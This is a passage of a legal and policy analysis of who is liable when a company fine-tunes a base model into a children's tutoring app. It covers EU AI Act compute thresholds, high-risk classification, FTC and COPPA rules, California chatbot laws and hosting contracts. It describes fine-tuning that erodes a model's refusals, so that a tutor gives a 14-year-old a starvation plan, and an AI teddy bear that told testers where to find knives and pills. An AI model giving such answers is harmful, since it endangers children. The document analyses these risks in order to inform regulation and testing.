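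Some modifiers do not know and cannot estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, so the Commission gave them substitute thresholds. If the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, because the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> is among the most capable. For any other model, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>23</sup>, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose.

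A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model takes on only some of a model provider's duties. It must document its own modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. The exception is when the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified version does too. In that case, the company must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

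The guidelines are not binding law. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, according to its *General FAQ*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has also warned that its approach may change as technology and the market develop. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a June paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, still cited the July 2025 test as current.

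### The calculation for the tutoring app

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six operations for each parameter and each token. Suppose the base developer trained its 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The tutoring company then trained it on 50 million more:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{original training:}\quad & 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}\\
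\text{one third of that:}\quad & 2.4 \times 10^{23}\\
\text{tutoring data:}\quad & 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (50 \times 10^{6}) = 2.4 \times 10^{18}
\end{aligned}$$

The fine-tuning used 100,000 times less compute than the threshold. Three passes over the data instead of one would still use more than 30,000 times less. If the company could not find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, a lower substitute threshold of about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations would apply, which is still about 14,000 times what the company used.

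The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out, and the company would need a third as many tokens as the base developer used, or 5 trillion, to reach the threshold. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an article by the law firm Orrick, notes that the guidelines leave open whether successive rounds of fine-tuning count together towards the threshold, and advises companies to keep track of them. That is sensible for a company with a large training budget, but the tutoring company would need 100,000 rounds to reach the threshold even if they did count together.

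The app company is more likely to become a model provider through a licence clause than through fine-tuning. Some developers may release a model outside the EU and clearly exclude its use in the Union. Under the guidelines, a company that sells a product in the EU containing such a model becomes the model's provider, even if it has not fine-tuned anything. The limit on duties for modifiers would not obviously apply. The company might therefore have to document a model it did not train, so it has good reason to check the licence before downloading the weights.

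Hosted fine-tuning also raises the question of who modified the model. The Commission decides this case by case, and a footnote in the guidelines lists control over the weights as a possibly important factor. A base developer that runs the training and keeps the tuned weights might therefore count as having modified its own model. The tutoring company would then not be a modifier, however much compute the fine-tuning used.

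### Why the threshold misses lost refusals

The amount of compute used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to whether a model still refuses harmful requests. None of the fine-tuning experiments described earlier used close to a third of the original compute, yet some greatly weakened safety behaviour and others greatly strengthened it.

The Commission designed the threshold to identify modified models that differ enough from the original to need their own documentation, not to detect lost safety behaviour. It set the threshold high so that most developers could build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". It made the threshold relative to the original model's training compute because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one. The test is also practical because a company can calculate its compute before it starts training,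 whereas nobody can know in advance whether fine-tuning will remove the model's refusals.

The European Commission justified giving the heavier duties to those who make large modifications to systemic-risk models partly because the original provider could not reasonably foresee how those changes would affect the risk. This part of the reasoning is weaker, because small changes can be hard to foresee too. In the experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, Llama's rate of harmful responses after fine-tuning on the same science questions depended heavily on whether the questions came first or last. The study did not measure systemic risk, but it gives reason to doubt that an original provider can predict the effects of a small fine-tuning job.

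Compute is only an indicator, so a regulator could in theory find a significant change in a model tuned with far less compute. Orrick reads the guidelines this way. But the FAQ says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and it mentions no test other than the one-third figure. The loss of refusals also fits the underlying test badly. The base model was always able to write a starvation plan, and fine-tuning only made it more likely to do so, so its capabilities may not have changed. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission does not let a developer avoid the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safety measures, so it evidently treats what a model can do as separate from the safeguards on it.

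A lower threshold would have done little to protect the pupil, because a company that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has mostly documentation duties. The duty to assess and reduce risks applies only to models with systemic risk. The documentation must cover testing and the results of any evaluation, but the tutoring company might be able to comply by stating that it had never tested the model's refusals.

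### Who answers for a slightly modified model

Almost all fine-tuning falls below the threshold. Under the guidelines, the modifier is then not a new provider, but Orrick points out that neither the guidelines nor the Act specifies who must keep the modified model in compliance. Orrick reads the rules as implicitly leaving the original provider responsible, even if that company did not make the changes.

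This might work when the base developer hosts the fine-tuning, since it has the training data and the tuned weights. It is almost unworkable for open weights, because the developer may not know who downloaded its model and the Act does not require modifiers to tell it what they changed. Orrick therefore recommends that developers write reporting duties and audit rights into their licences. Without such terms, it is quite possible that nobody will update the model's documentation. Orrick warns that this could undermine the Act's transparency aims, because new training data can give a model different biases and risks.

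Orrick also suggests an exception, drawing on the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. It argues that a licensee becomes the provider if it markets the modified model under its own name or trademark. A broad reading would cover the tutoring company, which sells the tutor under its own brand. But the Commission wrote that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant, and the company puts its brand on the tutor rather than the model. The exception would be a more serious concern if the company offered its tuned model to other app makers under its own brand.

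### When a tutor is high-risk

The tutoring company's duties as provider of the *system* depend mainly on whether the tutor is *high-risk*. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. Before they sell the system, they must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. The rules for other systems are much lighter and mainly concern transparency, but the Act's prohibitions still apply, including the ban on exploiting children's vulnerability.

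Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need an independent safety check under EU law. Others are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III to the Act. The annex's education section covers four purposes: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explain these categories with examples.

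None of the European Commission's examples for education matches the tutoring app exactly, but several are close. The table compares the examples with possible versions of the tutor.

| What the tutor does | High-risk? | Closest example in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Explains homework and keeps no marks | Probably not | A language app that pupils use by choice, with no credential |
| Corrects mistakes, but teachers do not use the results for grades | Probably not | A pronunciation tool that only gives the learner feedback |
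| Writes end-of-unit reports that teachers use when they grade | Yes | A learning assistant whose reports inform final grades |
| Marks tests that count towards a final grade | Yes | A grading and feedback system |
| Tells the school which pupils belong in the advanced class | Yes | A placement tool for incoming students |
| Chooses each pupil's next lesson from earlier answers | Unclear | A companion for neurodivergent pupils that adapts the material |

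The last row is the hardest case. Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including when those outcomes are used to steer a pupil's learning at school. Taken literally, this wording covers almost any adaptive tutor. The examples in the Commission's guidelines depend much more on grades. One example, a companion for neurodivergent pupils, adjusts the pace and format of lessons in real time but appears to fall outside the category because it is not intended to determine grades or assess learning. A court could take the broader view, since the guidelines cannot override the Act.

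The basic homework tutor is also slightly more likely than the language app to be classified as high-risk. The Commission stresses that pupils use the language app of their own accord, whereas schools buy the tutor and may set work on it. That difference alone probably does not make the tutor high-risk if it evaluates nothing, but a company that relies on the comparison would be wise to record its reasons.

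The app company cannot use its terms of use to settle whether its system is high-risk. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, explain that under the draft guidelines regulators may infer a system's intended use from promotional and technical material, and that a contract term banning high-risk use is not enough if other material contradicts it. If the company's brochure promises teachers "grades in seconds", a clause that forbids grading will not help much. Giving a teacher the final say over each grade will not help much either. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, although high-risk systems must have it.

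The Act exempts some systems that only do minor work, such as preparing material for a human assessment or averaging existing grades. The exemption does not cover systems that *profile* people, which broadly means using personal data to evaluate them automatically. A tutor that reports each pupil's strengths and weaknesses would probably be profiling them.

The high-risk classification has little to do with the injury. In education, the Commission is mainly concerned that a faulty system could block someone's path to a school, a qualification or a livelihood. A tutor that marks biology tests is therefore high-risk and one that only explains biology probably is not, even if both run on the same tuned model and would give a 14-year-old the same starvation plan. Had the tutor been high-risk, though, its provider would have had to identify foreseeable risks to health and safety, which now include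 the loss of refusals through fine-tuning, and a regulator could have asked to see the tests.

### How Article 25 moves a provider's duties

A school or a reseller can also become the provider of a high-risk system that another company made. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways this can happen. They rarely apply to the tutoring company, because Article 25 covers taking over an existing AI *system*. A company that builds a tutor from downloaded weights starts with a model, so it is the tutor's first provider.

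Suppose instead that the company sells a high-risk version of its tutor, one that marks tests. A textbook publisher that puts its own name on this version becomes the provider, though the two companies can divide the obligations differently in their contract. A school network that fine-tunes the tutor on its own lesson notes also becomes the provider if the change counts as a *substantial modification* and the tutor remains high-risk.

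The remaining way to become a provider is to give a system a new purpose, which requires no technical change. A school that buys the basic homework tutor and uses it to mark exams may become the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr gives a similar example of a company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants. Other cases are harder to classify, such as university teachers who use a chatbot to draft exam questions and model answers but mark the students' work by hand. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. That concern seems right, since few schools could carry out a conformity assessment.

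In each of these situations, the earlier provider stops being the provider of that system. Under the product liability directive, by contrast, the family can hold both companies liable for the full amount. The AI Act still requires the earlier provider to cooperate with the new one. Under amendments from 2026, this includes supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. The earlier provider has none of these duties if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

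A base developer that supplied only a model falls under a different rule. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs, and the 2026 amendments added AI models to the list of parts. Most free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, so a publisher of open weights would apparently need a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on its model. A standard licence might count as that agreement, though Article 25 does not address this. Schnurr also notes that a supplier may not be able to avoid this duty by forbidding high-risk uses, because the exception for such bans appears only in the rule on earlier providers.

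### Fine-tuning a tutor that has already passed its assessment

The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. The modified system then needs a new assessment. The original fine-tuning of the high-risk tutor is not a substantial modification, because the company did it before the first assessment, but adding chemistry the following year could be one.

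This test suits the problem much better than the compute threshold because it depends on what a change does to the system. A small fine-tuning job that removed the tutor's refusals could affect compliance with the risk-management rules, while a much larger one that left them intact might not. Schnurr proposes that the Commission list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risks, and his own list includes fine-tuning on different data, replacing guardrails and reconfiguring filters.

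The company has some control over the outcome, because changes that it planned and assessed at the start do not count. For example, it could state in its first assessment that it will add a subject every year and that the tutor's failure rate on a fixed range of risky questions will stay below a set limit. Schnurr calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice. A broad assessment saves work later only if the company stays within the limits it set, and it has to test the tutor's refusals after each round of fine-tuning to know whether it has.

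Several minor changes could also add up to a substantial one. Schnurr suggests that regulators might periodically check for this, while acknowledging that it would add to the burden on companies. The losses that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured over repeated rounds of training support the idea. A change of base model also needs attention, because if a host retires the old model and the company tunes a new one on the same dialogues, the tutor may look identical to pupils but refuse different requests.

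The substantial modification test never applies to the basic homework tutor, because a system that is not high-risk has no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. Schnurr raises the same problem for general-purpose systems. The company could retrain the tutor repeatedly, and the tutor could lose all its refusals, without this counting as a substantial modification under the AI Act. The same change could still count as substantial under the product liability directive, which has its own test for products that no other safety rule covers.

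### The dates

The EU has postponed the high-risk rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The first of these standards, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

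| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III purposes, including education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

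The high-risk rules did not yet apply in December 2026, even to a tutor that marked exams. If the pupil was injured then, the family could not use a breach of those rules to ask a court to presume a defect. They would have to rely on a breach of another mandatory safety rule or on the directive's other presumptions.

The delay may keep some tutors outside the rules even after the new dates. According to Modulos (2026), a company that sells AI compliance software, high-risk systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. That deadline would probably cover tutors in many state schools. A company could therefore gain by launching before December 2027 and then not changing the design significantly. It is also unsettled whether another round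 of fine-tuning counts as a significant change.

The Commission has promised guidance on several of these questions. Its list of planned publications, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. Schnurr was still waiting for them in June 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published either by early December. It also does not appear to have adopted the final version of its guidelines on high-risk systems. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that there is no formal timetable for that version.

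## Extra duties when the users are children

The high-risk rules depend on what an AI tutor does with marks and placements, so they apply in the same way whatever its users' ages. Other rules that do depend on age make it harder to excuse a failure to test, and some let public authorities act before any child is hurt.

### Care, consent and small print

Reasonable care depends partly on who will foreseeably use the product. Many adults would distrust a starvation plan from a chatbot, but a 14-year-old may well follow one, especially if the app came from school. The earlier cost comparison assumed one injury for every 100 harmful answers. At that rate, when fine-tuning caused only a small rise in harmful answers, a $15,000 test prevented about $7,200 of harm a year. If children acted on dangerous answers often enough to cause one injury for every 40 harmful answers, the same test would prevent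 about $18,000 of harm a year and be worth its cost.

The company cannot rely much on its terms of use either. Even if the pupil had to accept, on first opening the app, that answers might be wrong and that the company was not liable for them, a minor can cancel a contract in most US states. Some courts, however, have held children to the terms of a service they kept using. A parent's consent may not help, because states disagree about whether a parent can give up a child's injury claim in advance. The school's contract with the company does not normally bind the pupil. In the EU, the new product liability directive prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit its liability to an injured person.

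Children also have longer to sue. Many US states pause the deadline for a child's claim until the child turns 18, so a pupil injured at 14 in a state with a two-year limit could sue until age 20. By then the company may need test results and model weights that are six years old.

### What "safe for kids" promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was hurt.

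Suppose the tutoring company's website calls the app "safe for kids", but the company relied on the base developer's good published test results and never tested the tuned version. Parents would take the claim to be about the app their child uses. The base model's results don't show that it is true, because they come from a different set of weights.

Under the FTC's substantiation policy, an objective claim implies that the seller had a reasonable basis for it when making it. In deciding how much evidence a seller needed, the FTC considers the type of product and claim, the consequences if the claim is false, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would consider adequate. A false safety claim about a children's product can have serious consequences, and testing the tutor is fairly cheap. The company could therefore break the law by advertising its tuned tutor as safe without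 testing it, even if the tutor refused every dangerous question. A negligence claim, by contrast, would require that the tutor had harmed someone.

The FTC can also call a practice unfair even if the company made no claim about safety. It has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Neither pupils nor parents could see that the refusals had weakened. The practice in question is releasing the tutor without testing it, and the main benefits of that are a small saving and an earlier launch, not the educational benefits the company would point to.

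Section 5 would do little for the injured pupil directly. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone, and the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* made it harder for the agency to recover money for consumers. The agency usually obtains an order governing the company's future conduct, with penalties if the company breaks it. The family cannot sue under Section 5. State consumer laws often allow private suits, but many cover lost money and not bodily injury.

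### State lawsuits and federal inquiries

State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws, and in 2026 they began using these laws against chatbot companies. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot harm case from a state. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general had urged more than a dozen technology companies to strengthen their safeguards.

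Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, the suit makes claims of deceptive and unfair practices, negligence and product liability. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that OpenAI ran LinkedIn advertisements telling parents that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections" and extra parental controls. Florida alleges that such assurances were false, which closely resembles the "safe for kids" example.

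Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*).

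No court had ruled on these allegations when the states filed them. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It said its version for teenagers has safeguards to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and that users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian. It also called for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company".

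None of these suits is known to depend on a customer's fine-tuning, but they show that a state can sue without waiting for an injured family to do so. Such suits can also be expensive to lose or settle. Levy reports that in August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims over children and social media, along with new safety measures.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had since demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs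 and change how it designs its models. The FTC has not shown that either company broke the law.

### COPPA protects data

The best-known US law on children and the internet is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). It requires online services aimed at children under 13, and services that know they have such users, to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information. It is a privacy law and sets no standard for what a chatbot tells a child. It also doesn't cover the injured pupil's data, because the pupil is 14.

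In 2022 the company once called Weight Watchers settled a COPPA case over Kurbo, a weight-loss app marketed to children as young as eight. The government alleged that the company had collected children's data without proper parental consent. The case did not depend on whether the app gave children good advice about food. The company paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any algorithms built from it.

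The tutoring company could face that remedy if it fine-tunes its next model on younger pupils' chats without valid consent, losing the tuned model as well as the data. Schools can consent on parents' behalf to data collection for educational purposes, but not for a company's other commercial purposes. The FTC's amended COPPA rule, which companies had to follow from April 2026, also requires separate parental consent before a company discloses a child's data for purposes not integral to its service. The agency gave AI training as an example, so the company could need separate consent to send young pupils' chats to a host for fine-tuning.

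### Do California's chatbot laws cover a tutor?

California has gone further than COPPA by regulating how chatbots treat children. Its first law on the subject, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers *companion chatbots*. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that responds in an adaptive, human-like way and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by seeming human and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The law excludes bots used only for customer service or certain business tasks, some video game characters and some voice assistants, but it has no exclusion for education.

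The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that a chatbot's purpose does not decide whether it counts as a companion unless one of the exclusions applies, so even a homework tutor could be covered. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, consider a system covered if it can recall a user's past interactions and can meet the user's social needs when asked to. On that reading, a tutor that forgets each chat and steers every conversation back to biology is probably outside the law, while one that has a name, remembers last week's argument with a friend and asks how the pupil is feeling may be inside it. Fine-tuning can also bring a tutor closer to the definition, because training on long, warm dialogues might make it better at meeting a pupil's social needs.

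Even if SB 243 covers the tutor, it does not mention eating disorders. It requires the operator to have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and adds duties towards users the operator knows are minors, such as reminding them to take breaks. The family would have to argue that a starvation plan is self-harm content, which is plausible but uncertain.

California's second law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, fits the case much better. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 because it might have effectively banned children from using conversational bots (DLA Piper, 2025). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the new law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and that OpenAI supported it. The table compares the two laws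 using their enacted texts; GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the newer one.

| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Which users get the protections for minors | Those the operator knows are minors | All users, unless the operator determines their ages |
| Risk assessment before release | None | For new and substantially modified chatbots |
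| Eating disorders | Not mentioned | Reasonable measures against encouraging disordered eating |
| Private lawsuits | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages |
| Civil penalties | None specified | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one |

Adam's Law keeps the definition of a companion chatbot. It exempts colleges that offer one only for educational use, but not schools for younger pupils, so a tutoring company cannot assume that classroom use puts it outside the law. The duties fall on the *operator*, who makes the chatbot available to users. That describes the app company better than a base developer that only publishes weights.

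Fine-tuning can trigger the rule on modifications, which requires an operator to assess the risks to children again after any update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". Adding chemistry to the tutor would probably qualify, and so might a change that removed its refusals. The same fine-tuning could use 100,000 times less compute than the EU's threshold and still require a new assessment in California. The assessment must summarise the results of evaluations for physical harm and other specified harms. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify running no other tests.

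The maximum penalty depends on what "affected child" means. Suppose 2,000 of the tutor's pupils live in California and the company negligently skips the risk assessment. The maximum for that violation is $10 million if every pupil counts as affected, but $5,000 if only the injured pupil does. The family could not sue over the missing assessment alone, because the law allows private suits only for breaches of certain other duties. One of those is the duty to take reasonable measures against encouraging disordered eating, so a starvation plan could give the family a claim. Companies with gross revenue below $500 million do not need the law's independent audits before 2032.

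None of this applied to an injury in December 2026. The text also seems to leave a gap, since SB 243's special duties towards minors end on 1 January 2027 but most of their replacements don't take effect until July.

Other states define which chatbots their laws cover differently. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that New York's law refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history or start conversations unprompted. A tutor without those features therefore has a better argument in New York that it isn't covered. Eichen and Leong report that Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. An app that pupils can open only through a school account may not be publicly available, but one that parents can also download probably is.

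### The AI Act's ban on exploiting age

The AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is whichever is lower.

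The pupil's family might point out that the company need not have intended the harm, because a harmful effect is enough. The hospital stay would count as significant harm. But the system must also *exploit* the pupil's vulnerability, and a single bad answer does not fit that word well. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices give a clearer example, an AI toy that keeps children playing by rewarding them for increasingly risky challenges. A tutor that praised the pupil every day for eating less would be closer to that. The case would be stronger still if the company had seen such chats and left the tutor running because they kept pupils engaged.

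The ban is probably a weak basis for action when fine-tuning accidentally removes a model's refusals, because most lost refusals do not involve the kind of manipulation it prohibits.

### What schools should check

England has more practical standards for school products. They are guidance from outside the EU, but a school anywhere could use them as a model. The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) says suppliers should test new versions of a product sufficiently before release and support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence". Some of the standards need action from companies further up the supply chain, such as the base developer, but the supplier that deals with the school is responsible for making sure they take it. The tutoring company could not meet these standards by passing on the base developer's test results.

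Several of the standards closely match the pupil's case. Filtering should keep working throughout a conversation, in different languages and despite common misspellings. It should also work when pupils use a school account on their own phones, so protection should not stop in the evening. If a pupil tries to get harmful content, the product should alert a supervisor at the school and direct the pupil to support.

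England's standards also discourage products that imply they have feelings or personhood, or that try to build relationships with pupils. An AI tutor that follows this advice is less likely to count as a companion chatbot under California law.

Britain's Online Safety Act names content that encourages eating disorders or gives instructions for them, which seems to include the starvation plan. But the department explains that the Act covers generative AI services that let users share content with one another or that search live websites, so a tutor that only composes answers may be outside it. The Children's Internet Protection Act in the United States has a similar gap. It requires schools that receive certain federal internet discounts to block some kinds of images, but not written advice.

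A school cannot inspect the weights, but it can put specific questions to the seller:

| Question | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| Did you test this version after its last fine-tuning? | The date, the number of questions, the failures by subject and the base model's results on the same questions |
| Do the safeguards last through long chats and work at home? | Results from conversations with several turns, on a pupil's account and device |
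| What happens when a pupil asks something dangerous? | The reply the pupil sees, and who at the school gets an alert |
| Which base model do you use? | Its name and version, and who is responsible for checking it |
| Do you train on pupils' chats or schoolwork? | A plain no, or the purpose, the legal basis and the permission required |

Staff can also make a crude check by asking the tutor ten varied, risky questions. This can expose a very unsafe tutor, but it can't replace the seller's tests. If fine-tuning has raised the failure rate to about 32%, the worst level in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, there is a 98% chance of at least one bad answer. If the tutor fails only one time in 100, the check would miss the problem about nine times out of ten.

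Alerts create work, and possibly liability, for the school. A safeguarding lead who receives an alert about a pupil's question on starving has a chance to prevent the injury, which nobody had in the original case. If nobody reads the alerts, the school will find it harder to say that it could not have known. Before buying, the school should decide who will respond to alerts and what happens at night and in the holidays.

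### The Kumma teddy bear

FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, which OpenAI cut off in 2025, is a close real-world parallel to the tutor. A small company built a children's product on other companies' models, and the product said things that parents would not expect. The consumer group PIRG examined Kumma and three other AI toys. Companies marketed these toys for children between 3 and 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

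The advertising lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit report that Kumma told PIRG's testers where to find knives, pills and plastic bags, as well as giving advice on matches. Combs (2025) adds that Kumma discussed sexually explicit topics in depth in conversations that lasted more than ten minutes, which a test made up of single questions could have missed.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its usage policies. It told Fox Business that its rules against endangering or sexualising minors applied to every developer using its models, and that it monitored and enforced them (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reports that FoloToy first promised to withdraw only the Kumma bear, then paused sales of all its products and announced an "end-to-end safety audit". By December the bear was on sale again. *Chatbot-powered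 toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that PIRG retested it and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks.

None of this coverage mentions fine-tuning. Futurism reports that the toy ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while Gizmodo reports that it drew on models from several companies, so it is unclear which model produced each answer. The instructions that gave the bear its personality might have weakened the safeguards, the models might already have had these faults, or FoloToy might have lacked a filter suited to small children. Kumma is therefore evidence that a model built for general use can be unsafe in a children's product, but not that fine-tuning caused the problem.

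For the tutoring company, the distinction affects the remedy more than the duty to test. If the base model was already unsuitable for children, restoring its original refusals would not be enough, and the company would need a different model or stronger safeguards around it. FoloToy seems to have fixed the reported faults within weeks of PIRG's report, which suggests it could have found and fixed at least some of them before selling the bear.

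## Contracts and insurance: who finally pays

The companies behind the tutor have usually agreed how to divide the cost before a pupil is hurt, often because one of them clicked "accept" on the other's standard terms. A contract normally binds only the parties to it, so these agreements don't limit what the family can claim from any company that the law makes liable. A company that has paid the family can then use the contracts to try to recover part of the money from another company.

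Three kinds of contract clause mostly determine who pays. In a *disclaimer*, a supplier declines to promise that its product is safe or suitable. A *liability cap* limits how much the customer can recover from the supplier. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's losses, such as the damages and legal fees from a third party's lawsuit.

### Terms for hosted fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), last revised on 10 January, put nearly all the risk on the customer. The company, which hosts fine-tuning, accepts "no responsibility or liability" to the customer for the creation of a tuned model. If someone sues over the fine-tuning or the model's answers, the customer must cover the company's losses and legal fees, with no cap. The customer can recover from the company at most $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater, unless the company was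 grossly negligent, committed fraud or wilful misconduct, or broke the law.

OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 had a similar structure. The customer is solely responsible for judging whether the answers suit its purpose, and must indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the customer's own applications, which would include the tutor. Liability is capped at 12 months' fees, but the cap does not limit either side's indemnities. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports the same 12-month cap in the current agreement, dated 1 January 2026.

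OpenAI makes one useful promise in its agreement, that the services will match their documentation in all material respects. The documentation describes safety checks on every fine-tuned model, so a customer might have a claim if OpenAI skipped them. The cap would still apply in most cases.

Under its service terms of 11 May, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, gives customers exclusive use of the models they customise, and the company that made the base model cannot access them. This protects the customer's work but prevents the base developer from checking whether the model still refuses harmful requests. A separate customer agreement covers AWS's general liability. Under a separate AI policy, AWS makes customers "and your end users" responsible for advice given using its AI services, but the policy does not bind a 14-year-old who never agreed to it.

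| | Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the customer can normally recover | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees | Set in a separate agreement |
| What the customer must cover | Claims over its fine-tuning, data and use of answers | Claims over its applications and content | Set in a separate agreement |
| What the host covers | No indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims over certain Amazon services |
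| Rules about children | No uploading of data from or about under-13s | No use by minors without a parent's or guardian's consent | Customer must obtain any parental consent that privacy law requires |

The indemnities that hosts offer cover claims over copyright and similar rights, not injuries. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, protect business customers if an answer infringes such rights. Customers lose that protection if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features, or had no right to use their fine-tuning files. AWS withdraws its protection if the infringement would not have happened without the customer's fine-tuning. The tutoring company could therefore get its supplier's help if a textbook publisher sued because the tutor copied its text, but not if the pupil's family sued.

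OpenAI also forbids customers from bypassing its "protective measures or safety mitigations". The tutoring company removed some refusals by accident, using a tool that OpenAI supplied for changing the model, so it is hard to call that bypassing. A customer that trained the model on harmful answers to remove its refusals would clearly breach the rule.

### Children in the small print

Some suppliers do not allow products for children. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective 23 March, prohibit using the service in any app directed towards under-18s or likely to be used by them. A company that built a school tutor on the service would breach these terms even if the tutor were safe.

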